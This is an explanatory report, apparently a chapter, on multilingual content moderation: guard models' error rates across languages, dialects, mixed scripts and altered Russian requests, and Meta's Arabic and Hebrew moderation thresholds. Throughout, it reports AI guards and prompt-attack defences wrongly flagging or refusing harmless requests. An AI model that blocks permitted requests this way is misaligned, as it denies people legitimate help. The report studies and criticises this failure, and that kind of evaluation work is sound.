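| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In English, the word list did worse than chance because it flagged a larger share of the look-alikes than of the implicit hate. Across all eleven languages, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are in French, but they are weak evidence for the guards because French annotators themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless statements hateful. The English standard is unusually strict because HateCheck kept only statements on which most annotators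 agreed, but 46 of the 50 combinations in the other languages also fell short.

### What greater capability changed

The 8B Qwen3Guard performed much better than the smaller version in nine of the eleven languages, averaging an AUC of 0.81 across those nine, compared with 0.65. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it did not improve. Speakers of most languages benefited, but the gap in AUC between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29 because the worst-served languages gained least.

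The bigger model was worse for Arabic speakers in one respect, as it missed 63% of implicit hate while the smaller model missed 50%. But it also flagged fewer harmless Arabic statements, 29% instead of 43%. These changes are mostly because the bigger model flagged fewer statements of both kinds, and it was only slightly better at telling implicit hate from harmless statements.

These are two sizes of one product, so they are weak evidence for a general law about capability. PolyGuard's results give it some support. Its average AUC in the nine languages was also 0.81, and it too was close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, despite having both languages in its training data. The form of that data may be the reason. Machine translation normally produces standard Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari, whereas the test uses Egyptian Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters. If so, PolyGuard was trained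 on both languages but on little text like what their speakers type.

### How large a gap can arise by chance

Chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst languages in a test, even if a system's true error rate is the same in all of them. Suppose that rate is 10% in ten languages, and testers try 100 cases in each. Every measured rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100. The highest of ten such measurements exceeds the lowest by about 3.1 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is 9.2 points. With 400 cases per language it is still 4.6 points, and comparing more languages makes it larger.

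A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, intervals meant to contain a true ten-point gap 95% of the time did so only 64–76% of the time. They recommend a permutation test instead, which randomly reassigns the results among the languages thousands of times and records the gap each time. The real gap is convincing only if it is larger than nearly all the gaps from these reassignments.

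Many statements in their own test come from the same template with a different group's name filled in, and a system tends to get all the statements from one template right or all of them wrong. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which makes the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent statements. About 140 statements are therefore as informative as about 50 independent ones.

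The largest differences remain well above chance after this correction. For the 8B guard, the gap in missed hate was 69 points, against 24 expected by chance, and without Hindi it was 55 against 20. The data only partly support one of Sabadin and colleagues' headline findings, that PolyGuard silences Arabic speakers most and, leaving Hindi aside, protects them least. The lack of protection is well supported. The false-positive rate was also highest in Arabic, but it was only 12.3 points above the lowest language's rate, and chance alone would produce a gap of 12.6.

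Testers need about 200 independent cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. They need about 800 to detect a rate of 15%. These numbers apply separately to harmless cases, harmful cases, and each type of harm testers want to compare.

### From written statements to live posts

All three guard models are built to classify requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Sabadin and colleagues presented each statement as if a user had typed it to a chatbot, and in that setting a cautious guard model might flag a quoted slur that a moderator would leave alone. The high false-positive rates may therefore be weak evidence of how the models perform on ordinary chatbot requests. The differences between languages are more trustworthy because the researchers presented the statements the same way in every language. However,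 the statements aren't exact translations of one another, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

The authors also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it. The authors favour that kind of system but test none, so the paper provides no evidence that one would do better. They disclose their interest and have released their code and the result for each test statement.

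The ranking of languages is less clear on live posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had native annotators and other speakers label 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English dominates Twitter. They scored publicly available models for detecting hate speech by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The mean score was 87% on HateCheck and 9% on the tweets.

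Much of the steep fall may reflect how rare hate is on Twitter. A model that ranks posts at random has an average precision equal to the base rate, which is about 70% in Multilingual HateCheck and was 0.7% on Twitter that day. About a third of the tweets the models scored highest were offensive but not hateful, a mistake that matters more on a real platform.

With the best model for each language, average precision on the tweets was 23% for European languages and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored only 10%, no better than Arabic, despite its large amount of training data. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this partly to political hate, which was common in English tweets but scarce in the datasets researchers use for training.

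### African languages

None of the eleven languages in the HateCheck suites is low-resource. *AfriHate* partly fills this gap with real tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Even collecting the tweets required local knowledge. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so searching for it returned many harmless tweets.

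The best model trained on all 15 languages had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 78 out of 100. It scored 91 for Swahili, which had by far the most training tweets, and 63 for Algerian Arabic. Overall scores can also hide a failure on hate speech, the most serious category. The model scored 74 for Yoruba overall but only 12 on Yoruba hate speech, which has just 150 examples in the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53 on Yoruba hate speech after seeing 20 labelled examples, so general-purpose models may help where training data are scarce. Even so, *AfriHate* warns against using models built on its data to remove posts automatically, and asks for native or near-native speakers to review their decisions.

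*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on chatbot conversations in ten African languages. Experts from six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, wrote questions in English. Language models then wrote safety rules and two conversations for each question, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers checked samples in only four languages. The conversations therefore reflect local concerns, but their language is less natural than that of *AfriHate*.

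The 8B Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 64 in English to 42 when both rules and conversations were in African languages. PolyGuard's rose from 58 to 61, but a program that flagged every conversation would score about 67 on a test with equal numbers of good and bad ones. The score of DeepSeek's much larger general-purpose model fell from 98 to 81. Error rates averaged over selected models were highest in Nyanja (44%) and Luganda (42%), which had the fewest test conversations, 39 and 74. With so few cases, their ranking as the two worst languages is uncertain, but the drop from English is too large and widespread to dismiss.

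Native speakers had a bigger part in the newer dataset from *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote the country-specific chatbot requests, but three people from each country judged whether each request was safe, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. The well-known guards Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harmful requests, while the other guards more often flagged safe ones. Guards that performed better in English often had a larger gap between English and the African languages, much as in the HateCheck experiment.

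But the gap isn't inevitable, since commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds, and an open model adapted to African languages reached an average F1 score of 91. Azime and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter classifier that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. A platform that can't afford a large model could still improve moderation in these languages with suitable data.

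### Mixed languages and borrowed scripts

Test data for code-switching, the mixing of languages within a sentence, are scarce. According to *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), a Hindi–English hate speech collection from 2018 that researchers still use has only 4,567 tweets, 1,656 of them hateful. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual tests to a Hindi version of HateCheck, and every model did very poorly on them.

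Those results don't show what happens to a post when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) compared 3,017 English statements with machine-written versions that mix Tamil and English in Latin letters. They trained a multilingual classifier on English. It allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

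| Outcome | English | Tamil–English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

The system changed its decision on about 27% of the statements when the languages were mixed. It allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. The low error rates in Tamil are misleading in much the same way as the low false-positive rate in Hindi. The system made few automatic mistakes because it left nearly two-thirds of the decisions to people.

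These figures depend heavily on the classifier. With one, MetaHateBERT, false positives rose from 2.9% in English to 43.6% in the mixed versions. The mixed text was also artificial. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues discarded about a quarter of it as unclear or wrongly labelled, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

They also tried sending a post to review whenever the English and mixed versions led to different decisions. False positives on the mixed posts fell to 4.6% and wrongly allowed hate to 0.3%, while the share sent to review rose to 35.5%. A platform would first need a reliable English version of each post and enough reviewers who read both languages. With too few reviewers, people who mix languages would face fewer wrongful flags but longer waits.

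## Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

Researchers can test public models on labelled statements, but the largest platforms' classifiers are private, so outsiders mostly learn about their errors from complaints, leaks and occasional commissioned reviews. Meta's handling of Arabic and Hebrew has led to all three. When Israel and Hamas fought in May 2021, Meta had a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. In the war that began in October 2023, it reportedly set a lower moderation threshold for Palestinians than for their neighbours.

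### An Arabic classifier and no Hebrew one

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah district of East Jerusalem grew into eleven days of rocket fire and airstrikes. Arab users accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported the Palestinians. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen recount in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) that some users tried to get past its moderation software by typing Arabic in its ancient form, without the dots that distinguish many letters.

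That September the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its review, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts*, in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating content at "significantly higher" rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of the difference in detection to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which partly follows US terrorism law. Hamas, which governs Gaza, is on the US list, and the policy banned praise of listed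 groups even for their work in government. Palestinians could therefore break the rule by making the kind of political comments that Israelis could freely make about their own government. Some of the extra Arabic flags were correct under Meta's rules.

In Hebrew, Meta's bigger problem was failing to remove violating content. According to internal documents and interviews, it left up more such content in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because it had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. However, Meta made both kinds of error in both languages. It wrongly removed posts by Israelis, and it missed Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas. Monitoring groups also recorded clearly antisemitic posts that Meta had left up.

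BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may have misread it, much as annotators misread African American English. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who knew only other dialects. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers were much more likely to understand the language and the context. These explanations are plausible, but BSR listed the dialect problems only as possible causes for Meta to investigate and published no test of the classifiers on Palestinian posts.

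One serious error, unrelated to dialect, began when a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta then hid the hashtag from its search results, days after Israeli police had entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers. People were using the hashtag to refer to the mosque.

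Wrong removals could also add strikes to users' accounts, which made their posts and accounts harder to find. The strikes stayed in place for users who never appealed. At the peak, Meta's caseload was up to ten times its usual size, and the company had too few reviewers in either language to handle it.

### What BSR could not measure

Nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts from Israel and Palestine broke Meta's rules, so BSR had no base rates from which to estimate how many removals to expect. Adjusting for the number of speakers doesn't solve this, because wrong removals per user also depend on how much each person posts and how often those posts concern subjects that the classifier tends to flag, and both can change sharply in a war. Meta also had no measure of how many rule-breaking posts it missed. BSR saw internal data but considered them too unreliable to publish in detail,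 and its report contains no error rates.

BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had caused unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but found no evidence of intentional bias. The evidence that these users were treated worse is fairly good, since internal data, individual cases and interviews with staff and users all support this, but the size of the disparity remains unknown.

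In its reply, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more. It promised to study another six and rejected one, a proposal to fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier.

BSR had also asked whether Meta could build a classifier for specific Arabic dialects. Meta replied that it was experimenting with a classifier to identify a post's dialect, which would help it choose a suitable reviewer. That could improve human review, but it would not by itself make the hostile-speech classifier more accurate on Palestinian Arabic. To improve accuracy, Meta promised only to take dialects into account "where possible" when it updated its classifiers.

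### From 80% to 25%

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 240 hostages. Israel then began its military campaign in Gaza. Hateful comments surged on Instagram. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), Meta managers tightened the automatic filters across the region, then tightened them further for the Palestinian territories alone.

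Senator Warren's office repeated the Journal's figures in a letter to Meta dated 14 December 2023. Meta normally hid a comment only when its system classified it as rule-breaking with at least 80% certainty. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose users post 10,000 comments, of which 876 break the rules, and a well-calibrated classifier scores them. It scores 300 comments above 80% (averaging 90%), 400 between 40% and 80% (averaging 60%), and 300 between 25% and 40% (averaging 32%). The other 9,000 average 3%.

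| Threshold | Comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Violating comments left visible | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 30 | 606 | 90% |
| 40% | 700 | 190 | 366 | 73% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 394 | 270 | 61% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% cuts the number of missed violations by more than half, but it also hides 13 times as many harmless comments. The exact numbers depend on the distribution of scores, but with any calibrated classifier, 60% to 75% of the comments that score between 25% and 40% are harmless. If Meta's scores were calibrated, lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% for the Palestinian territories hid more harmless comments than violating ones.

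Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson told the Journal the company had to lower the threshold in the Palestinian territories to get the same results as elsewhere, because more comments from there broke the rules. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally everywhere, and Muslim employees objected on an internal forum. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment," one wrote.

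The two sides wanted different kinds of equality. Meta wanted readers to see about as little abuse from the Palestinian territories as from elsewhere. Some of that abuse was cruel; Ynetnews describes Hamas supporters mocking murdered and kidnapped Israelis. The employees wanted commenters to be treated the same wherever they were. If abuse is more common in one place, a company often can't achieve both kinds of equality with the same classifier.

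Meta's decision has a better argument behind it than the one its spokesperson gave. A score of 40% is calibrated to the ratio of abusive to harmless comments in the developers' data. If that ratio rises while the wording of each kind of comment stays the same, the score understates the true probability of abuse. A 40% score means odds of 2 to 3 that a comment breaks the rules. If the ratio rises sixfold, the odds become 4 to 1, which is what a score of 80% meant before. On this reasoning, a 40% threshold after a sixfold rise is no harsher than an 80% threshold in peacetime. For a 25% threshold to be equivalent, the ratio would have to rise twelvefold.

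Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, but does not separate abusive comments from harmless ones. The wording of harmless comments probably changed too, because people in Gaza were writing about bombs and dead relatives. A hostile-speech classifier may well score such comments higher than everyday chat, in which case even a large rise in abuse would not justify such a low threshold. Meta could have checked this by asking speakers of Palestinian Arabic to label a random sample of the comments that scored between 25% and 40%. Its later updates on BSR's recommendations do not report the results of any such check.

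For the BBC investigation *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, Nour, Tidy and Farag (2024) saw leaked documents showing that Instagram increased its moderation of Palestinian users' comments after October 2023. Meta told them that any implication of deliberate suppression was "unequivocally false". This denial is compatible with the reported thresholds, which could hide many harmless comments without anyone intending it.

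### "Palestinian terrorists"

In the same month, Instagram's automatic translation wrongly added the word "terrorists" to some users' profiles. These profiles contained "Palestinian" in English next to a Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic word *alhamdulillah* ("praise be to God"). The English translation read "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", according to the Guardian's *Instagram apologises for adding terrorist to some Palestinian user profiles*.

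Meta declared an internal emergency and traced the mistranslation to hallucination, meaning the translation model had produced content with no basis in the original. The Verge's *Meta's moderators can't agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023) quotes the Journal's account of the investigation. Instagram corrected the translation to "Thank God", and Meta apologised.

The profiles combined two languages, two scripts and an emoji in a few words, which gave the model little context. It most likely made up for this with an association from its training data. The immediate harm was to the users' reputations, but a moderator or classifier that relied on the translation would also have judged the users on words they had not written.

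Warren's letter mentions a report that Instagram hid comments containing the Palestinian flag emoji as "potentially offensive". An emoji needs no translation, so this can affect users writing in any language.

### The Al-Shifa video

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 confirms that Meta lowered thresholds after the attack but gives no percentages. The decision concerns the classifier that removes violent and graphic posts, whereas the Journal's figures were for hiding comments. The change applied to content in all languages from Israel and Gaza. Israel National News reported that in a companion decision about a video of a hostage, the Board listed hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment among the policies affected.

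In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video filmed at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital, apparently after a strike. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army. Meta's software removed the post, then rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers indicated with high confidence that the post broke the rules. No person reviewed the post until the Board chose the case.

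Meta then reversed its decision. It could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. Meta agreed that even if the video did show them, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the error, but the classifier's confidence was so high that Meta might have removed the post under the old threshold too. A classifier can correctly recognise a bloody scene in a video and still lead to the wrong decision, because Meta's exception depends on why someone shared the video. Using the same kind of score to decide the appeal was likely to repeat the mistake.

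Meta withheld strikes when software removed a video for matching one that specialist staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board describes this protection only for matched videos, not for posts like this one, which a classifier had scored. The Board welcomed the measure but considered it insufficient, because people still could not share evidence of possible abuses.

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. But it said safety did not justify erring towards removing graphic videos that document or condemn possible war crimes, since people near the fighting may need the information. As of 11 December 2023, nine weeks after the attack, Meta had not restored the old thresholds.

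### Hebrew hate speech left up

Lowering a classifier's threshold has no effect on text that the classifier doesn't score. Meta told the Oversight Board in September 2023 that it had carried out BSR's recommendation on Hebrew classifiers. According to the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, Meta admitted internally soon after 7 October that it was not using the Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. A company that has launched a classifier can truthfully mark such a recommendation as complete even if an important part of its service doesn't use the classifier.

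Meta also measured its Hebrew errors less systematically. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a programme in which experts recheck moderation decisions in languages such as English, Spanish, Thai and Arabic and calculate an accuracy score. According to the internal documents, scoring some Hebrew decisions was "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". A former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers.

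Palestinians are the most likely targets of the Hebrew posts that critics want removed. In its weekly update for 13–19 October 2023, the Palestinian digital-rights organisation 7amleh (also known as the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media) reported more than 103,000 cases of hate speech or incitement against Palestinians among 120,000 Hebrew posts it had collected since the attack.

The number covers social media in general, so it does not measure how much hate Meta missed. 7amleh's automated "Violence Indicator" identified the cases. A share of 86% would be implausible in a random sample of Hebrew posts, so 7amleh must have collected posts likely to be hateful, used a tool that flags far too much, or both. 7amleh had earlier welcomed Meta's Hebrew classifier and asked the company to publish data on how well it detects hate speech. Those data would be much more informative than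 either side's count of flags.

### What users' complaints can show

Complaints provide better evidence of wrongful removals. Cristiano (2026), in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021-2025*, analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh about Facebook and Instagram. Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them after 7amleh intervened. It never answered 1,355 of 7amleh's 2,828 appeals. Of the cases where Cristiano could identify the rule involved, 57% fell under the policy on dangerous organisations, which BSR had singled out.

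These cases come from people who believed that Meta had treated them unfairly and knew where to complain. Cristiano acknowledges that they are not a random sample. They cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many harmless Palestinian posts Meta left alone, and they include no comparable set of complaints in Hebrew. They do show that Meta made hundreds of decisions it would not defend.

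Cristiano also argues that Meta's moderation became less accurate after 7 October, because Meta reversed 2.2% of decisions before that date and 44.2% after it. These percentages represent 17 and 330 cases, far fewer than the 926 reversals in the full dataset, so they must come from a subset. The rate may also have risen because Meta became more willing to admit mistakes or because users submitted clearer ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that errors increased, although they probably did, given the lower thresholds.

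Magdy and colleagues gathered 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict. Ten Arab annotators read each post. In about 60% of their judgements, the post broke none of Facebook's rules, and in 71% the annotator would have left it up. The second figure is higher because some of the disagreement was with the rules themselves, which a more accurate classifier would only enforce more consistently. The posts came from users willing to share them, and the study had no Hebrew posts or Israeli annotators for comparison.

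### Meta's progress reports

By September 2024, Meta had replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and allowed more political discussion of them (Meta, 2024). It had also accepted the Oversight Board's advice on *shaheed*, an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr" that Palestinians often use when mourning civilians. Cristiano found that complaints involving the word fell after Meta changed its approach in July 2024, though the dataset contains only 17 such complaints. Policy changes like these can prevent false positives without making a classifier better at interpreting Arabic.

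In its final update that December, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, a new system had identified the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritized sending them to moderators likely to understand it. Meta had said the system was meant to make moderation of high-severity content more precise. It said it expected fewer errors but gave no error rates from before or after the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system reduced errors.

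The company also dropped two recommendations that would have helped people assess its moderation. It will not track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, and it has stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes. It cited limited resources and other priorities. Neither update mentions the lower thresholds of 2023 or when Meta restored them.

### Classifiers trained on Arabic dialects

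Recent tests of public models suggest that large gaps between dialects are avoidable. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 chatbot prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. They trained MARBERTv2, a small language model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 97 out of 100 in Palestinian Arabic, 95 or 96 in four other varieties, and 85 in Moroccan.

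The Palestinian test is limited because all 400 safe prompts are in the adult content category, and all the unsafe ones are in other categories, such as violence and hate speech. A model could score perfectly by telling the topics apart. The test therefore can't show whether the classifier would allow a harmless Palestinian post about violence, the kind at issue in the war. The score of 96 for Syrian Arabic is more convincing, because the safe Syrian prompts cover several topics, including violence. It may also be relevant to Palestinian posts, since the two dialects are closely related.

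Moroccan Arabic was the hardest dialect in that test but not in *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), which tested models on sexist YouTube comments. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments. The researchers trained two small Arabic models on about 1,500 comments per dialect and compared them with five larger language models given only eight examples.

| Average F1 score | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
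|---|---|---|---|
| Two small trained models | 75 | 74 | 76 |
| Five prompted language models | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra alone | 78 | 74 | 84 |

The gap between the best and worst dialects was 2 points for the trained models, compared with 12 for the prompted ones. A modest amount of dialect data can therefore narrow the gap considerably. In the eleven-language test, by contrast, even the better guard models were close to chance on implicit hate in Egyptian Arabic, although the tasks are too different to compare scores directly.

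Off-the-shelf moderation services can do badly on a dialect by missing toxic comments or by flagging harmless ones. In *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, Assoudi (2025) found that services from OpenAI and Mistral caught only about 47% of toxic Moroccan comments. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, caught 94% but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on the dialect caught 81% and had the highest accuracy. Assoudi founded the company that sells this classifier, and the company helped label the test data, so the classifier's lead may be exaggerated.

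Newer models make fewer errors, but they can still misjudge a community's norms. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best overall scores in Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, yet 71% to 86% of its errors were false positives. It often flagged religious advice about modest dress that the native speakers did not consider sexist. The small trained models handled this advice better but missed more of the subtle sexism. A platform that switched from one of them to GPT-5.6 Terra might become more accurate overall but wrongly flag religious users more often.

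## Guard models given garbled or translated text

Researchers have tested classifiers on dialects and mixed languages using matched versions of the same text. Two teams ran similar tests on guard models in autumn 2026. One altered Russian chatbot requests, partly with changes that keyboards and typing habits produce, and the other translated instructions that people give to AI agents.

### Russian in capitals, in Latin letters and on the wrong layout

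Many Russian speakers switch their keyboards between Cyrillic and Latin letters. If they forget to switch, *privet* ("hello") comes out as "ghbdtn". People without a Cyrillic keyboard transliterate, writing Russian words in Latin letters. Others leave Caps Lock on or never use capitals. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested how such habits affect their guard, a small 0.6-billion-parameter model that labels each request safe or unsafe.

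They assembled 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests, matched by topic so that harmful requests about drugs, for example, have harmless counterparts about pharmacology. They then made eight altered versions of nearly every request. The table leaves out three alterations that scatter capitals or symbols through the text, which few people do by accident.

| Form of the request | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
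|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Informal rewording | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Transliterated | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |

On the same 450 harmless requests, the wrong layout raised the guard's false positive rate about fivefold, from 5.3% to 26.2%. The guard flagged only 1.6% of a wider set of 4,234 unaltered harmless requests, but that set contains many easier requests, so using it as the baseline would overstate the increase as sixteenfold.

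For every alteration except lower case, the guard made more errors of both kinds. No change of threshold can restore both rates.

Changing the input is more promising. If an operator converted every request to lower case before scoring it, a request in capitals would become identical to its lower-case version, so on these requests the false-positive rate for capitals would fall from 17.3% to 3.3% and the miss rate from 7.0% to 4.6%. Wrong-layout text is also easy to convert back, because each key always produces the same wrong letter, but software would first have to recognise the mistake. Transliteration is harder to reverse because people spell the same Russian word in several ways. The released guard does none of these conversions.

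How much a false positive inconveniences the user also depends on why the input was degraded. Someone who typed on the wrong keyboard layout will usually notice the gibberish and retype it in a few seconds, but a traveller with no Cyrillic keyboard can't fix the problem so easily.

Informal rewording increased misses most, although it does not change the spelling system. The guard's training data did not include this alteration. Many people normally write informally, so a low miss rate on formally worded tests may be weak evidence of how well the guard performs in live use.

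### Other guards on the same requests

Oblakov and colleagues ran 14 other guards on the same material. The next table gives the average over all eight alterations for six of the fifteen guards.

| Guard | False positives, original | False positives, altered | Misses, original | Misses, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 7% | 24% | 38% | 16% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
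| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 7% | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| SingGuard (2B) | 1% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 3% | 3% | 10% | 21% |

Llama Guard 4, from Meta, flagged more requests, both harmful and harmless, when the text was altered. It wrongly flagged 24% of the altered harmless requests, but it also caught many harmful ones that it had missed in normal Russian. Two older versions of Llama Guard changed in the same direction. The other twelve guards all missed more harmful requests after the alterations. YuFeng-XGuard's misses doubled while its false-positive rate stayed at 3%, so ordinary typists would notice no difference, but the people the guard is supposed to protect would be less safe.

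The rises in false positives are somewhat exaggerated for every guard, because the rates for original text come from the wider, easier set of harmless requests. Oblakov and colleagues published the original-text rate for the matching 450 requests only for their own guard, so YuFeng-XGuard may have flagged fewer of those requests after they were altered than before.

A bigger weakness in the comparison between guards is that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers wrote the test requests, used them to make decisions during development, and ran all the rival guards themselves, once each. This probably favors their guard, so its lead on unaltered Russian is weak evidence that it is the best choice. The increase in its false positives is more credible, since the developers had no reason to exaggerate it.

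The developers also kept one small Russian set aside until the guard was finished. The guard flagged 40 of the 71 harmless chatbot replies in it (56%), compared with 4.3% in a set used during development. The reserved replies were all role-play, which may be unusually difficult, but an operator can't assume that the developers' error rates will hold for other text.

### Why odd spelling can look like an attack

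A guard model can learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm if developers add disguised harmful requests to its training data but few harmless requests with similar spelling.

Suppose 20% of the harmful training examples have odd spelling, but only 1% of the harmless ones do. Odd spelling is then 20 times as common among harmful examples, so a classifier that learns this pattern multiplies the odds of harm by 20 when it finds odd spelling. A harmless request that would otherwise score 5% goes from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 20 to 19. Its score rises to 51%, and a guard with a 50% threshold flags it.

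Individual words can cause similar errors. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested defences against hidden instructions meant to take control of a chatbot. Adding a single word common in the attack data raised refusals of harmless requests by 40–50%, while comparable words had no such effect. Some defences also refused the second of two harmless tasks up to 90% of the time, although they handled the same task correctly on its own.

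The obvious remedy is to alter harmless training examples too. If 20% of harmful and harmless examples alike have odd spelling, odd spelling no longer indicates harm, and the multiplier falls from 20 to 1. Oblakov and colleagues did this with eight alterations, five of which are also in their test, and it probably helped. They had considered labeling data for their guard with a 32-billion-parameter model, but in a smaller comparison that model flagged 83% of harmless wrong-layout requests, while their guard flagged 25%.

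That rate is still high, possibly because the guard recognises only part of the altered text. The harmless test requests share their topics with harmful ones, so flagging a request is reasonable when the guard recognises a word for a drug but not the surrounding words about pharmacology. The guard may also have learned to associate odd spelling with harm, but this may not be the main reason, because the altered requests in the training data included slightly more harmless examples than harmful ones.

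Further training mostly traded false positives for misses. When the developers rebalanced the altered examples for the released version, false positives on wrong-layout text fell from 35.8% to 26.2%, but misses rose from 6.1% to 12.5%. A later version reduced those false positives to 22.2%, and reduced false positives on OR-Bench-hard, a public test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 61% to 20%. But misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the developers rejected this version because their rule allowed no significant worsening. Under that rule, even a large benefit to harmless users can't make up for a small loss of detection.

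### The same mistake with languages

Developers can also train a guard to flag text because of its script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a pair of open guard models from the company Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful training examples. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both harmful requests and harmless counterparts on the same topics into 46 languages.

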